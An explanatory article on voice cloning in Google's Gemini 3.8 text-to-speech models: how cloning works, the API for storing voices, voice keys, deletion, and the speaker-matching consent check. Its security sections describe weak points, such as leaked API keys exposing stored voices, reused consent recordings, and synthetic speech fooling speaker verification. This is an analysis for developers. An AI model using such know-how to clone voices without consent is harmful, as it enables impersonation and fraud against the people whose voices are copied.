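# Voice Cloning in Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Its Consent Checks

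## What voice cloning is and what Google released

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Screen readers, satellite navigation, phone menus and audiobook tools use it. Voice cloning makes a TTS model speak in a particular person's voice, using a recording of that person. A decade ago, this usually took hours of studio recordings and separate training for each voice. Current models need a few seconds of audio and no further training.

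On 23 September 2026, Google added voice cloning, which it calls voice replication, to the text-to-speech (TTS) models in Gemini, its family of AI models. It released two new TTS models that day, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS. A developer uploads about 30 seconds of a person's speech, called the reference audio, and a consent recording in which the same person agrees aloud to have their voice copied. The model can then read new text in that voice.

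### How a model copies a voice from a short sample

A computer stores sound as a series of measurements. The Gemini TTS models output 24,000 of them per second by default, according to Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*. Predicting speech one measurement at a time is slow, so many recent systems compress the audio first. A neural network called an audio codec cuts the sound into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more whole numbers, called audio tokens. Each token points to an entry in a fixed table, the codebook. A matching network turns the tokens back into sound. Because the tokens come from a fixed set, a model can predict them much as a language model predicts the next word of a text.

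Suppose that x is the text to be read, r the tokens of the reference audio, and a₁, a₂ and so on the tokens of the new speech. At each step the model estimates

P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x, r),

the probability of each possible next token given the new speech so far, the text and the reference audio. It picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The speaker's voice enters only through r. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were. The copying works because a recording that begins in one voice nearly always goes on in that voice, and the training data contain a very large number of such recordings. The likeliest continuation of a sample of somebody's speech is more speech by the same person.

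Microsoft's VALL-E made this method widely known. Wang, Chen, Wu and colleagues described it in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), where "zero-shot" means that the model copies speakers who were not in its training data. They trained it on about 60,000 hours of English speech, then gave it a three-second recording of a new speaker to copy. The codec produced 75 frames per second, with eight tokens per frame, each from a codebook of 1,024 entries. The first token in each frame carried the coarse shape of the sound, and the other seven added progressively finer detail. VALL-E generated the coarse tokens one frame at a time, then added each layer of detail in turn, generating that layer's tokens for all frames at once.

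Three seconds of audio come to 1,800 tokens on that scheme, and VALL-E had no other information about a given speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues found that the output could keep the emotion of the sample and the acoustics of the room where the speaker recorded it, as well as the voice.

A speaker embedding is a more compact way to tell a model whose voice to use. It is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that summarises how a voice sounds. A separate network computes it from a recording. Engineers train that network on speech from thousands of people, so that two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones, whatever words anyone happens to be speaking. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

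cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A TTS model can take the embedding as an input next to the text and generate speech to fit it. Much of a speaker's rhythm and phrasing drops out in the summary, which is the price of compactness. Embeddings also have a use outside synthesis: they let software judge whether two recordings come from the same person, and a consent check depends on a judgement of that kind.

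Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in January 2026, is a recent voice cloning system that supports both methods. Like VALL-E, it uses a three-second recording of the speaker. If the user supplies only the recording, the system computes a speaker embedding from it. If the user adds a transcript, the model treats the pair as an example to continue, which keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. The Qwen team trained the system on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, over eighty times the amount used for VALL-E. One of its two codecs uses 12.5 frames per second with 16 tokens per frame, a third of VALL-E's token rate.

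Google asks for a sample ten times as long. A longer sample gives a model more of the speaker's range to work from and an automatic speaker check more speech to compare. Google has not said publicly whether it chose the length for either reason.

### What is known about Google's method

Google has not published the architecture of either 3.8 model. The closest it comes to a technical description is in the developer guide, where it writes that the models are "trained to anchor on the audio reference first". This remark appears in a passage on keeping a voice consistent between requests. Google advises developers there to leave out instructions such as keeping the same timbre, because extra text makes the voice drift more. It also advises them to choose a different voice if they want to change a speaker's age, gender or permanent accent, rather than use the field for style directions.

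So the reference audio affects who seems to be speaking more than written instructions do. This is consistent with a model that generates speech conditioned on a recording, as VALL-E and Qwen3-TTS do, but Gemini could use audio tokens, a speaker embedding, both or something else. Google makes the remark about its 3.8 TTS models in general, not just about replicated voices. The preset voices may therefore also use stored reference audio, though this is a guess from one sentence.

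If Gemini does work this way, it could copy almost any voice without special preparation for that speaker. A recording taken from a podcast or a voicemail greeting would work as well as one the speaker made for the purpose. Nothing inside the model would distinguish permitted copies from forbidden ones, so enforcing consent would depend on the checks that Google places in front of it.

### The release of 23 September 2026

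Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced Google's two models, Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, quotes their description of the change as "transforming voice generation from static presets into a dynamic creative studio". Flash TTS is for creative work such as games, audiobooks and podcasts. Flash-Lite TTS is cheaper and meant for large volumes of speech. Google aims it at dubbing and voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with callers or customers. Google lists more than 130 languages for Flash TTS and more than 100 for Flash-Lite.

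Developers got both models on release day through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Google's models, and Google AI Studio, a website for trying the models out. Google is also adding them to products for ordinary users. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, reported that Flash TTS was coming to Gemini Notebook, the research tool formerly called NotebookLM, and Flash-Lite TTS to the video editor Google Vids. Google's guide lists AI Studio and the API as the ways to use voice replication, so the arrival of a 3.8 model in Notebook or Vids doesn't show that people can clone voices there.

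Press accounts differ from Google's documentation on which models can clone voices. Constantin attributes the ability to Flash TTS, and Keverenge mentions it only for that model. But Google's table of supported models lists voice replication for both Flash TTS and Flash-Lite, and Google gives "reliable voice replication" as one reason to choose Flash-Lite. The documentation is the better authority. The difference matters somewhat because it means cloning is available in the model Google built for cheap bulk production as well as the one for studio work.

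A cloned voice can be used for conversation as well as narration. Google has a separate product for live spoken dialogue, the Live API, and recommends TTS where the audio must follow a text exactly. But its guide also explains how to build a voice agent from the TTS models. A language model writes each reply, so the agent can answer questions that nobody scripted in advance. The developer then sends the reply to the TTS model as a separate request. The chosen voice, which can be a replicated one, keeps the speaker's identity constant from turn to turn.

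### Prebuilt, designed and replicated voices

A developer generating speech with a 3.8 model has to choose a voice, and most of the options involve no cloning. The simplest is a prebuilt voice. Google provides 30 studio voices, with names such as Kore and Puck, and a larger library searchable by language, accent, pitch and other traits. The size of the library is a little unclear. Loupia (2026), in *Gemini 3.8*, reported a rise from 30 voices to more than 2,000, and Constantin and Keverenge give the same total, but the figure in the developer guide is "hundreds of additional voices".

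Voice design creates a new synthetic voice from a written description, without a recording of a person. The description can cover the speaker's role, accent and other characteristics. Constantin reports that one of Google's examples is a high-energy DJ from Melbourne. The developer gets back a short audio sample and a voice ID, which begins with "voice_" and points to the stored voice.

Voice replication copies a person's voice. The developer supplies the reference audio and the consent recording, and receives a voice ID of the same form. Under another option, Google does not store the voice, and the developer receives a temporary voice key instead. Google's *Voice replication* calls these "persistent voice IDs or stateless client keys".

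After that point, designed and replicated voices work in much the same way. A developer puts the voice's identifier into a request, and the model generates speech in that voice. A single request for a two-person scene accepts only prebuilt voices, so a developer who wants a custom voice in a dialogue has to generate each turn separately and join the audio. This restriction is a small inconvenience and should not be counted as a safeguard.

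Voice replication uses reference audio to steer the result towards a particular person's voice. Voice design uses a written description, which might produce a voice that resembles a real person by luck or by repeated rewording, but the developer has no recording to steer it towards that person. Google's documented procedure therefore requires the consent recording for replication and has no equivalent step for voice design.

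### Earlier Gemini models had preset voices only

Google's TTS models before version 3.8 offered neither voice design nor voice replication. In its documentation for the Gemini 2.5 models, Google told developers to pick a voice name from a prebuilt list. Google's *Improving Gemini Text-to-Speech models for better control and capabilities* presents a later update to those models, which dealt with style, tone and the consistency of characters in dialogue. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS followed on 15 April 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, Meshram and Gubin (2026) described its "Audio Profiles", which are written notes on how a character should sound. These notes shaped the performance of a preset voice. In Google's current table of models, the entries for voice design and voice replication are blank for both Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS.

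Google had already been working on voice cloning for some time. The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash* reported that the site TestingCatalog had found a hidden "Create Your Voice" option in AI Studio. Clicking it opened a window for recording or uploading audio, but the feature did not yet work. The option appeared under a preview model for live audio, whereas Google eventually released voice replication in its TTS line.

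SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, is a current safeguard that predates the cloning feature. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS already added it to all its audio, when the voices were ones Google had chosen. Meshram and Gubin described the watermark as a way to help prevent misinformation.

### The safeguards and the harm they address

Somebody can use a cloned voice to make a relative, an employer or a politician appear to say things they never said, and can use the result to deceive or steal. To prevent such misuse, the French AI company Mistral forbids users of its voice model to impersonate others, clone voices without explicit consent or commit fraud. Before Google's model can copy a voice, the developer must supply the consent recording, and an automatic check compares its speaker with the speaker in the reference audio. All speech the model generates carries the SynthID watermark, and audio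 in a replicated voice also carries C2PA content credentials, which are signed metadata that record how a file was made. According to Keverenge, AI Studio blocks voice replication in several regions, including the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois.

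## Creating, storing and deleting a cloned voice

Google's developer guide covers creating and using a replicated voice in some detail, but it has much less on deleting one. A company whose app reads newsletters aloud in their writers' own voices would need to do all three. It would create a voice for each writer who signs up, use it when a new issue comes out, and delete it when the writer leaves.

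The company has to choose at the start between a stored voice with a voice ID and a temporary voice key. This choice determines much of its workload and much of the risk to its writers.

### The creation request

The company's server creates a voice by sending a request to a Gemini API address ending in `/v1beta/voices`. The request includes the company's API key, a secret string that tells Google which project the request belongs to. Google groups a customer's work, usage limits and bills by project.

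Google uses the same address for voice design and voice cloning, and the `type` setting distinguishes them. It is "prompted" for a designed voice and "replicated" for a cloned one, which also requires the reference audio and the consent recording. Another setting, `store`, controls whether Google keeps the resulting voice. It defaults to True, so Google stores the voices of a company's writers unless the developer changes it.

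A writer could record both clips in the company's app without dealing with Google directly. The app would send the clips to Google through the company's server, and Google would check them and return an identifier to the company. The company, not the writer, therefore holds the account and the identifier, which becomes a problem when the writer wants the voice deleted.

Google seems to have worked on a simpler arrangement earlier in the year. Google's *Class ReplicatedVoiceConfig*, an April 2026 reference page for its Java library, describes a setting with two fields, one for a voice sample and one for the sample's file format. It accepts only 16-bit WAV files with a sampling rate of 24 kHz. It has no field for a consent recording, a voice ID or a voice key. The request for speech apparently included the raw sample. The page doesn't show whether anyone outside Google could use the setting,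 or whether Google checked consent in some other way.

In the 3.8 models, creating a voice is a separate step, which lets Google check consent before any cloned speech exists. It also saves a lot of uploading, because requests can send a short text ID for the voice instead of the recording. In the April format, 30 seconds of audio takes up 30 × 24,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes.

### Using the voice in a speech request

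When a new issue comes out, the server sends a separate request for speech. The request contains the model name, the text to be read and, optionally, a short style direction such as "casual, friendly". The voice ID or voice key goes in the field that would otherwise hold the name of a prebuilt voice such as Kore.

By default, Google sends the company a complete WAV file. Google can also stream the audio as the model generates it, or encode it in mu-law or A-law, the formats that telephone systems use. The company can therefore use a replicated voice on a phone line without converting the audio itself.

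Both 3.8 models can replicate voices and accept identical requests, so a developer can switch between them by changing the model's name. Google's guide doesn't say outright that a voice created once works in both, but the shared request format suggests it should. The newsletter company could then use Flash-Lite for daily issues and Flash for a special edition.

Two-speaker requests can't use custom voices, so the company has to generate each turn of a conversation between two writers separately and then join the audio. Each WAV file starts with a 44-byte header describing the audio, so the developer has to remove the header or request raw audio before joining the turns.

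The speech request in Google's guide has no field for a consent recording. Google checks consent when the company creates the voice, and after that the company can have the voice read any text that Google's content rules allow. One complaint on Google's developer forum is that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, wrongly rejected a passage as prohibited content. But a content filter can't detect whether a writer would have agreed to say an ordinary sentence. If a writer consents to having their newsletter read aloud, the API also lets the company use the voice in a mattress advertisement. Any narrower limit has to come from the writer's agreement with the company.

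### Voice IDs and voice keys

The table compares the two storage modes, using limits and lifetimes from Google's guide. The last entry for voice keys is an inference from the fact that Google doesn't store the voice.

| | Voice ID | Voice key |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `store=True` (the default) | `store=False` |
| Who keeps the voice | Google | The developer |
| Number allowed | 200 per project, shared with designed voices | No limit stated |
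| Lifetime | One year after the last use | Seven days |
| If the developer loses it | The API can list the project's stored voices | The developer has to create a new key |

The limit of 200 applies to all custom voices in the project, so a company that has already designed 150 voices for fictional characters can add 50 cloned voices of real people.

Within weeks of the release, Google changed its description of how long a stored voice lasts. In late September 2026, it gave the period as "1 year" without saying when the year began. By late October, Google specified in a note in the guide that the year restarts each time the developer generates speech with the voice. Using the voice as the base for "remixing", which presumably means making a new voice from an existing one, also restarts the year. Google automatically deletes a voice that goes a full year without either. Another line in the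 guide still gives a plain one-year lifetime, but the note is more specific and is probably the rule that applies.

A cloned voice expires one year after its last use rather than one year after its creation, which makes a large difference to the speaker. Suppose a writer records their consent on 1 October 2026, and a company uses the cloned voice to read the writer's weekly newsletter. If the year ran from creation, the voice would expire on 1 October 2027, and the company would need a consent recording to create it again. That would at least give the company an occasion to ask whether the writer still agreed. Because the year runs from the last use, the voice never expires as long as the newsletter keeps coming out. Even a company that no longer needs a voice can keep it from expiring by generating one word a year.

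A voice key works differently because the developer keeps it and sends it back to Google with each speech request. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* describes an older cloning product, separate from Gemini, that uses the same approach with what Google calls a voice cloning key. A key made from American English speech can also produce speech in German, French, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese.

Google's guide does not explain what a Gemini voice key contains. It calls the keys "stateless", which in software usually means that the server keeps no data between requests. If Google uses the word that way, the key must contain the voice itself, probably encrypted and with an expiry date that Google can check. Alternatively, Google could be storing the voice on its servers and erasing it after seven days, with the key only pointing to that copy. Developers would see the same behaviour either way.

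The length of a key would be good evidence of whether it contains the voice or is only a pointer to it. A pointer needs only a few dozen characters. A speaker embedding of 256 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 1,024 bytes, or about 1,400 characters when written as text. Audio tokens take more space. In VALL-E's scheme, a 30-second recording becomes 30 × 75 × 8 = 18,000 tokens of 10 bits each, which is 22,500 bytes, or 30,000 characters, though Google's codec may well be more compact. A key of 40 characters could not hold a voice by any of the usual methods, while one of several thousand probably would. Anyone with access to the API could check by creating a key and counting its characters.

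### Serving 5,000 writers

If the app had 5,000 writers, it would need 25 projects at 200 stored voices each. Google's guide sets the limit per project but doesn't cover whether a company may open more projects to get around it, so building a product on 25 projects would be risky.

The guide lists API calls for creating, fetching and listing voices, but none for deleting one. If voices can't be deleted, a departed writer's voice takes up a place for a year after their last issue. An app that loses ten writers a month would, after the first year, have about 120 of its 200 places filled by the voices of departed writers. That seems a strange way to run a quota, which is some reason to think that a delete function exists elsewhere in the API or in AI Studio.

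Voice keys avoid the limit but last only seven days, so covering a full year takes 53 keys per writer (365 / 7 = 52.1, rounded up). For 5,000 writers, that is 265,000 creations a year, or about 726 a day. A careful developer would renew each key a day early in case something failed, which raises the figures to 61 keys per writer and 305,000 creations a year.

The guide gives no rate limit for creating Gemini voices, but Google Cloud's older product allows 10 key creations per minute per project. If Gemini's limit is similar, creating the daily 726 would take a little over an hour. Renewing all 5,000 keys at once would take more than eight hours, so the company would do better to spread the work over the week. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle unless Gemini's limit is far lower.

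Cost is harder to judge because the guide doesn't list a price for creation requests. In October 2026, a user on Google's developer forum asked how Google calculates usage for each operation in the Voices API. At a hypothetical price of one cent per creation, the whole app's creation charges would be $2,650 a year. At ten cents, they would be $26,500, and the company might reconsider those 25 projects.

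Most apps would not need a valid key at all times, because the company needs one only while generating audio, and the finished recording still plays after the key expires. For a monthly newsletter, the server could create a key on publication day, generate the issue and discard the key. That takes 12 keys a year per writer instead of 53, or 60,000 a year for 5,000 writers. The saving disappears for a weekly newsletter, and an app that lets listeners request new speech at any time would have to keep keys ready or make people wait. The company could also combine the two modes, storing voices for its 200 busiest writers and using keys for everyone else.

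### Whether each renewal needs the consent recording

Google's guide describes replication as using reference and consent audio, with no exception for voice keys. It doesn't describe a way to extend a key. Taken literally, the guide implies that a company must create the voice again with both recordings to renew a key. It doesn't specify whether the company may send the same consent recording each time.

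Asking the writers to record the consent statement again for each renewal would be impractical, because they would have to do it 53 times a year to keep an app reading their newsletters. If Google requires a new recording each time, voice keys are suitable only for short jobs, such as narrating a single audiobook within a week. If it accepts the old recording, the renewals can run automatically without the writers noticing.

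Google Cloud's older cloning tool gives some reason to expect the second. In its English consent statement, the speaker confirms that they own the voice and consents to Google using it to create a synthetic voice model. The statement includes no date, expiry or one-time code, so nothing in its wording would make an old recording unusable. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, is stricter. It issues a phrase for the speaker to read, and each phrase works once and only for a short time, so a developer can't submit an old recording again.

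Automatic renewal affects privacy because the developer has to keep each customer's original recording for as long as the customer stays. The recording also goes to Google every time a key is created, even though the developer might have chosen voice keys so that Google would hold less of its customers' data. In the April file format, reference audio for 5,000 writers takes up 7.2 gigabytes, and sending it for all 265,000 key creations would mean uploading about 380 gigabytes a year. Google would receive each writer's recording 53 times a year, compared with only once if it stored the voice.

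### What a thief could do

For a company with stored voices, the most damaging thing to have stolen is probably its API key. Developers leak these keys fairly often, for instance by leaving them in published code or building them into a phone app. In Google's examples, the API key is the only credential a request carries. A thief wouldn't need to know any voice IDs, because the API can list a project's custom voices and filter for replicated ones. A project can have at most 200 voices and one page of results can hold up to 1,000, so a single request could return them all. If the company had labelled each voice with the writer's name, the thief would also know whose voices they were.

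The thief could then generate speech in any of those voices without submitting a consent recording, and each use would restart that voice's one-year clock. Once the company notices, it can stop this by replacing the API key, but it can't take back audio the thief has already generated. Thirty seconds of clean generated speech, which the thief can get from one request, is enough to clone the voice again in another system that doesn't require consent.

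Narrower permissions would limit the damage from a leaked API key. Speechify gives its keys scopes, or lists of permitted actions, and separates permission to list voices from permission to generate speech. Someone who stole a key that could only generate speech would need to get the voice's identifier elsewhere before using the voice. Google's guide doesn't describe any such scopes for voices.

A voice ID is much less useful to a thief than an API key. Google's voice list returns the voices belonging to the requesting project, which suggests that an ID works only inside its own project, though the guide doesn't confirm this.

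Google doesn't specify in its guide whether a voice key works only in the project that created it. Every speech request also needs an API key, so if voice keys are tied to projects, a thief would need the company's API key as well. If they aren't, the thief could sign up for an API key and use the stolen voice key from their own account for up to seven days. The usage and charges would appear on the thief's account, and the company would have no sign that anything was wrong. A developer with two projects could test this in a few minutes by creating a voice key in one and trying it in the other. Until someone publishes the result, it is sensible to guard voice keys like passwords.

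Voice keys have one clear security advantage. Google has no stored voices to list, so a thief can't get anyone's voice with a leaked API key alone. The thief would also have to break into the systems of the company using the API to get its voice keys.

A thief who did break in might find something more useful there, though. A company that renews its keys automatically has a reference recording and a consent recording by the same person for each writer. Google asks for both when it creates a voice, and they don't expire. Unless Google rejects consent recordings that it has seen before or that came from another project, the thief could submit a pair from their own account, and a check that compares the speakers would find a match. A company that lets Google store its voices can delete both recordings once the voice exists, leaving no such pair to steal.

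### Whether Google keeps the recordings

Google's guide gives retention periods for voices and voice keys, but not for the recordings used to create them.

To offer stored voices, Google has to keep something made from the reference audio. This could be a speaker embedding, from which nobody could recover the original words. But Google's remark about anchoring on the audio reference fits at least as well with a model that uses the recording itself, or its audio tokens, which a codec can turn back into sound. If Google stores tokens, keeping a voice for a year means keeping a slightly lower-quality copy of the recording for a year. If a voice key contains tokens, the developer would have that copy instead.

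The consent recording isn't used to generate speech, so Google could delete it as soon as the check is over. Google might prefer to keep it as evidence in case a speaker later denies having agreed. It's unclear whether `store=False` affects the consent recording, since Google's guide applies the setting to the voice and doesn't mention either recording. A company that may have to prove a writer's consent should keep its own copy, preferably somewhere other than the server that holds its API key.

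Some other providers are more explicit. Speechify keeps the speaker's recording as the consent record for the voice. OpenAI's *Voice Consents* lists API calls for creating, retrieving, updating, listing and deleting consents as separate items. Mistral keeps the sample from which it clones a voice and lets the developer download it. The developer can therefore see what Mistral holds, but someone who steals a Mistral API key may also be able to get the person's recording. Google's guide mentions a downloadable audio preview only for designed voices.

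### How a speaker could have a voice deleted

If one of the writers leaves the app on 1 March 2027 and wants their voice deleted, they would have to start with the company, which has the account and knows the voice ID. If the company finds a delete function, it can use it. It can also stop using the voice and wait for it to expire, in which case Google would delete it around 1 March 2028. Until then, anyone with the company's API key can still use the voice, and a single use restarts the one-year wait. An engineer who tests every stored voice in December 2027 would unintentionally postpone the deletion to December 2028.

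Google's guide is written for developers and gives speakers no procedure for finding or removing a copy of their voice. A writer whose former company ignores them could still contact Google, and in some places privacy law may require a company to act on such a request. But the writer doesn't know the voice ID or the project, so Google would need the company's name, or a new recording of the writer to compare with the voices it has stored.

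Every voice key expires within seven days of its creation. But the company can make another as long as it has the two recordings, so to have the cloned voice deleted, the writer has to persuade the company to erase them. Neither the writer nor Google can check that it has done so, because the company keeps these recordings on its own servers.

Deleting the voice also doesn't remove audio that the company has already generated, including any that other people have downloaded. And if the company used the writer's voice as the base for a remix, the new voice may have its own ID and one-year time limit. Google's guide applies the rule on remixing to stored voices in general, without excluding replicated ones, and doesn't explain what happens to a remix when the original is deleted. The writer's best protection is to ask about remixes before recording anything.

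## How the consent recording is checked

As Constantin reported on release day, Google creates a voice only if the speaker in the consent recording matches the speaker in the reference audio. If the newsletter company sent one writer's reference audio with another writer's consent recording, Google should refuse the request.

The developer guide doesn't specify the words the speaker has to say, the languages accepted, the error a developer sees after a refusal, or how similar the two voices have to be. Google has a separate documentation page for voice replication, where a developer can look for the wording before recording anyone.

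### The wording of the consent statement

Gemini may use the same consent sentences as Chirp 3, Google's older cloning product, but nothing in the guide confirms this. For Chirp 3, Google Cloud provides a fixed sentence for each language. The English one is 21 words long and begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". The Mandarin one uses a verb closer to "authorise" than "consent".

Google Cloud's consent sentence doesn't name the company that will use the voice, so the same recording would work for any Google customer. Microsoft has the speaker state their own name and the company's name. If Microsoft checks those names, a mattress company would not be able to use a recording that a writer made for a newsletter company.

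Google's guide lists the languages that the models can speak, but a person may not be able to give consent in all of them. Microsoft requires the consent statement to be in the same language as the voice samples. If Google had that rule for Gemini, it would need an approved sentence in each of more than 130 languages, including Acehnese and Kabyle. If it accepts only a few languages, some speakers will have to read out a sentence they don't understand, which makes their consent less meaningful.

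### Checking the words

A consent check can test which words the speaker says and whose voice it is. Constantin mentions only the voice. But a check on the voice alone would accept any second clip of the same person, so Google very probably checks the words as well. A developer could find out by submitting two recordings of their own voice, with unrelated words in the consent recording.

Speechify's *API*, a notice to the company's developers, describes the opposite gap. Speechify used to check the consent phrase but didn't reject a recording in a different voice, so an account holder could read the phrase in the speaker's place. Its documentation already listed an error code for a mismatched speaker, but the system didn't return that code until later. Outsiders can't tell from documentation alone whether a check is running, and this includes Google's short description.

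To check the words, software transcribes the recording and compares the transcript with the required sentence. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words replaced by a different word, D the number missing, I the number added and N the length of the required sentence. The check has to tolerate some errors, because speech recognition makes mistakes even when the speaker doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the software gets each word wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. It would transcribe all 21 words of Google Cloud's sentence correctly with probability 0.95²¹, or about 34%. A check that demanded a perfect transcript would refuse two honest speakers in three. Allowing up to three errors would bring the refusals down to about 2%.

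But three errors are enough to reverse the meaning of a consent statement. Changing "I consent" to "I do not consent" adds two words, for an error rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, so this check would accept a recording of somebody refusing. A sensible design would require an exact match for the few words that express consent and allow some errors in the rest.

Honest speakers also need to know why a recording failed. Speechify returns separate errors for a misread phrase, a different speaker and a recording with too little usable speech. A speaker who stumbled over a word can read the phrase again. If the software wrongly reports a different speaker, a second reading in the same noisy room may not help.

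### Checking the speaker

Speaker verification is an automatic test of whether two recordings come from the same person. The usual method is to compute a speaker embedding from each recording and accept the two as the same person if the cosine similarity of the embeddings reaches a threshold. Most current systems do something similar, but Google hasn't said in its guide whether its consent check does.

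Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the reference audio gives (2, 2, 1) and the consent recording gives (2, 1, 2), then

s = (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

If someone else records the consent and their recording produces the vector (1, 2, −2), its similarity to the reference is 4/9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the software accepts the writer's own recording and rejects the other person's.

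Real voices don't separate so cleanly. One person's recordings vary with the microphone, the room and the state of their nose, and some strangers sound alike. Any threshold therefore produces some errors:

false acceptance rate = P(s ≥ τ | different speakers)

false rejection rate = P(s < τ | same speaker)

A higher threshold admits fewer impostors but refuses more honest users. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. It is useful for comparing systems, but a company can choose a different threshold.

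These rates have become very low on standard tests. Researchers often use VoxCeleb1, a collection of clips from celebrity interviews on YouTube. In 2020, Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck reported an equal error rate of 0.87% for ECAPA-TDNN, a network that many later projects adopted. The rate was 2.12% on a harder list of pairs, in which both speakers have the same sex and nationality. Li, Cheng and Li (2025) lowered these rates to 0.12% and 0.55% by building on a speech model with about 600 million parameters.

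A consent check could do better or worse than that. The comparison is easy if a writer records both clips on one phone in one sitting, because the microphone and room are the same. It is much harder if the company has a studio recording from 2019 and gets the consent over a bad phone line. The software also has far less speech from the consent recording than from the 30-second reference audio, because a 21-word sentence takes about eight seconds at 150 words a minute.

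The impostors may also differ from those in the test. VoxCeleb1's standard list pairs speakers more or less at random, but the person who reads a consent sentence for someone else may well be a colleague, a brother or a daughter. The results on the harder list are probably a better guide, though that list isn't made up of siblings either.

### What the error rates mean for a million attempts

Google's guide gives no error rates, so the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that developers make 1,000,000 attempts to create a voice and that impostors make 1% of them. Suppose also that the check wrongly accepts 1% of the impostors' attempts and wrongly rejects 3% of the genuine ones.

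| | Attempts | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 990,000 | 960,300 | 29,700 |
| Impostors | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |

The check stops 99% of the impostors, but three quarters of the people it refuses are honest. Google's support staff would hear from many of the honest users it refused, but from very few of the people whose voices were copied by the 100 impostors it accepted, because most of those people wouldn't know. That creates commercial pressure to lower the threshold. If a lower threshold cut false rejections to 1% and raised false acceptances to 4%, Google would refuse 19,800 fewer honest users and admit 300 more impostors.

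Wrongly accepting an impostor also does much more harm than wrongly rejecting an honest user, because the impostor gets a working copy of someone else's voice and the honest user loses only a few minutes.

Most honest users who are rejected would try again. If the errors on each attempt were independent, a second try would leave only 891 of the 29,700 locked out, but it would also admit another 99 impostors. In practice the errors aren't independent, because someone with a poor microphone or an unusual voice is likely to fail repeatedly. The number of tries Google allows therefore affects security as much as the threshold does, but the guide doesn't mention a limit.

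### Synthetic speech

In an ordinary speaker verification test, the impostors speak in their own voices. Synthetic speech is a harder case because developers of cloning systems aim for a close match and often measure their progress with the same kind of similarity score. *Reproduce-and-Improve*, a test of an openly available cloning model by the non-profit research group LAION, reports speaker similarities of 0.67 and 0.70 between cloned and original speech, depending on how LAION chose the best of eight takes. The scores came from an ECAPA network, a type that Desplanques and colleagues designed for recognising speakers.

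In *SASV 2022*, a report on a competition held that year, Jung, Tak, Shim and colleagues reported that an ECAPA-TDNN system had an equal error rate of about 1.6% against other human speakers and about 31% against synthetic and converted speech. The higher figure understates the problem because the threshold that produces it also refuses 31% of honest users. A threshold that honest users would tolerate would accept more of the synthetic speech. The synthetic and converted speech in the test also came from systems built before VALL-E.

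The usual remedy is a second model that looks for signs that speech is synthetic, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado, Tak and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the fifth in a series of research competitions for such detectors. The organisers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 29% and 36%, where random guessing would score 50%. The best entry that used only the competition's training data reached 8.6%, and the best that was allowed to use outside data reached 2.6%.

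Good detectors exist, and a consent check without one would be weak against synthetic speech. But detectors also flag some honest users' recordings as synthetic. In the illustrative example, a 2.6% false alarm rate would mean refusing 25,740 of the 990,000 honest recordings, nearly doubling the number of honest users turned away. At 8.6%, it would be 85,140. The competition data are also two years old, and detectors often do worse on speech from generators they weren't trained on, so the 2.6% rate is not a reliable estimate for the voices of late 2026.

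Google could scan each consent recording for its own SynthID watermark and refuse any that has it. This would hardly affect honest speakers if false alarms are rare, but it wouldn't catch speech from another company's model. Google's guide doesn't mention a scan or any other test for synthetic speech in consent recordings.

### What a match establishes

The check makes the simplest misuse harder. Someone who has only a 30-second podcast clip of a politician doesn't have a recording of the politician reading the consent sentence. Before 2026, many cloning tools required only a ticked box, which is a much weaker check than a spoken sentence in the right voice.

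A match is still only evidence that the same voice is in both recordings; it doesn't show whose voice it is. A bank that recognises customers by voice first confirms a customer's identity by other means, such as a passport, and stores a voiceprint under that name, so a later match identifies a known person. Google's check, as Google has described it, compares two new recordings with each other. If a company labels the resulting voice with a famous writer's name, the check has no record of that writer's voice to compare it with.

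A match also does not show that the speaker was present when the company sent the request. The consent recording might be a year old, or it might come from one of the stolen pairs of recordings discussed in the previous section.

It is even harder to establish that the speaker understands what they are agreeing to. Someone can read a 21-word sentence aloud without realising that "a synthetic voice model" can be made to say anything, or that the company can keep it for years. A child who can read could also say the sentence. If Gemini's wording resembles Google Cloud's, the speaker agrees to the creation of a voice but isn't told what it will be used to say.

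Someone might also record the sentence under pressure, for example if an employer tells its call centre staff to do so on their first day. Their voices would match, and speaker verification is particularly bad at detecting reluctance because engineers train embedding networks to give similar results for one person in any mood. Otherwise, people would fail the check whenever they were tired or upset. The better the network does this, the less the score reflects how the speaker felt about reading the sentence.

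The outcome of a dispute over whether a writer agreed would therefore depend on other evidence, such as a contract, emails or an account of what the company told the writer. The consent recording would help mainly by showing that the writer had once said the words.

### One-time phrases, live recording and liveness tests

Several measures could make the recording stronger evidence that the speaker chose to consent. The best known is the one-time phrase. Speechify already issues one, and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, published a working demonstration called a "voice consent gate" in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025).

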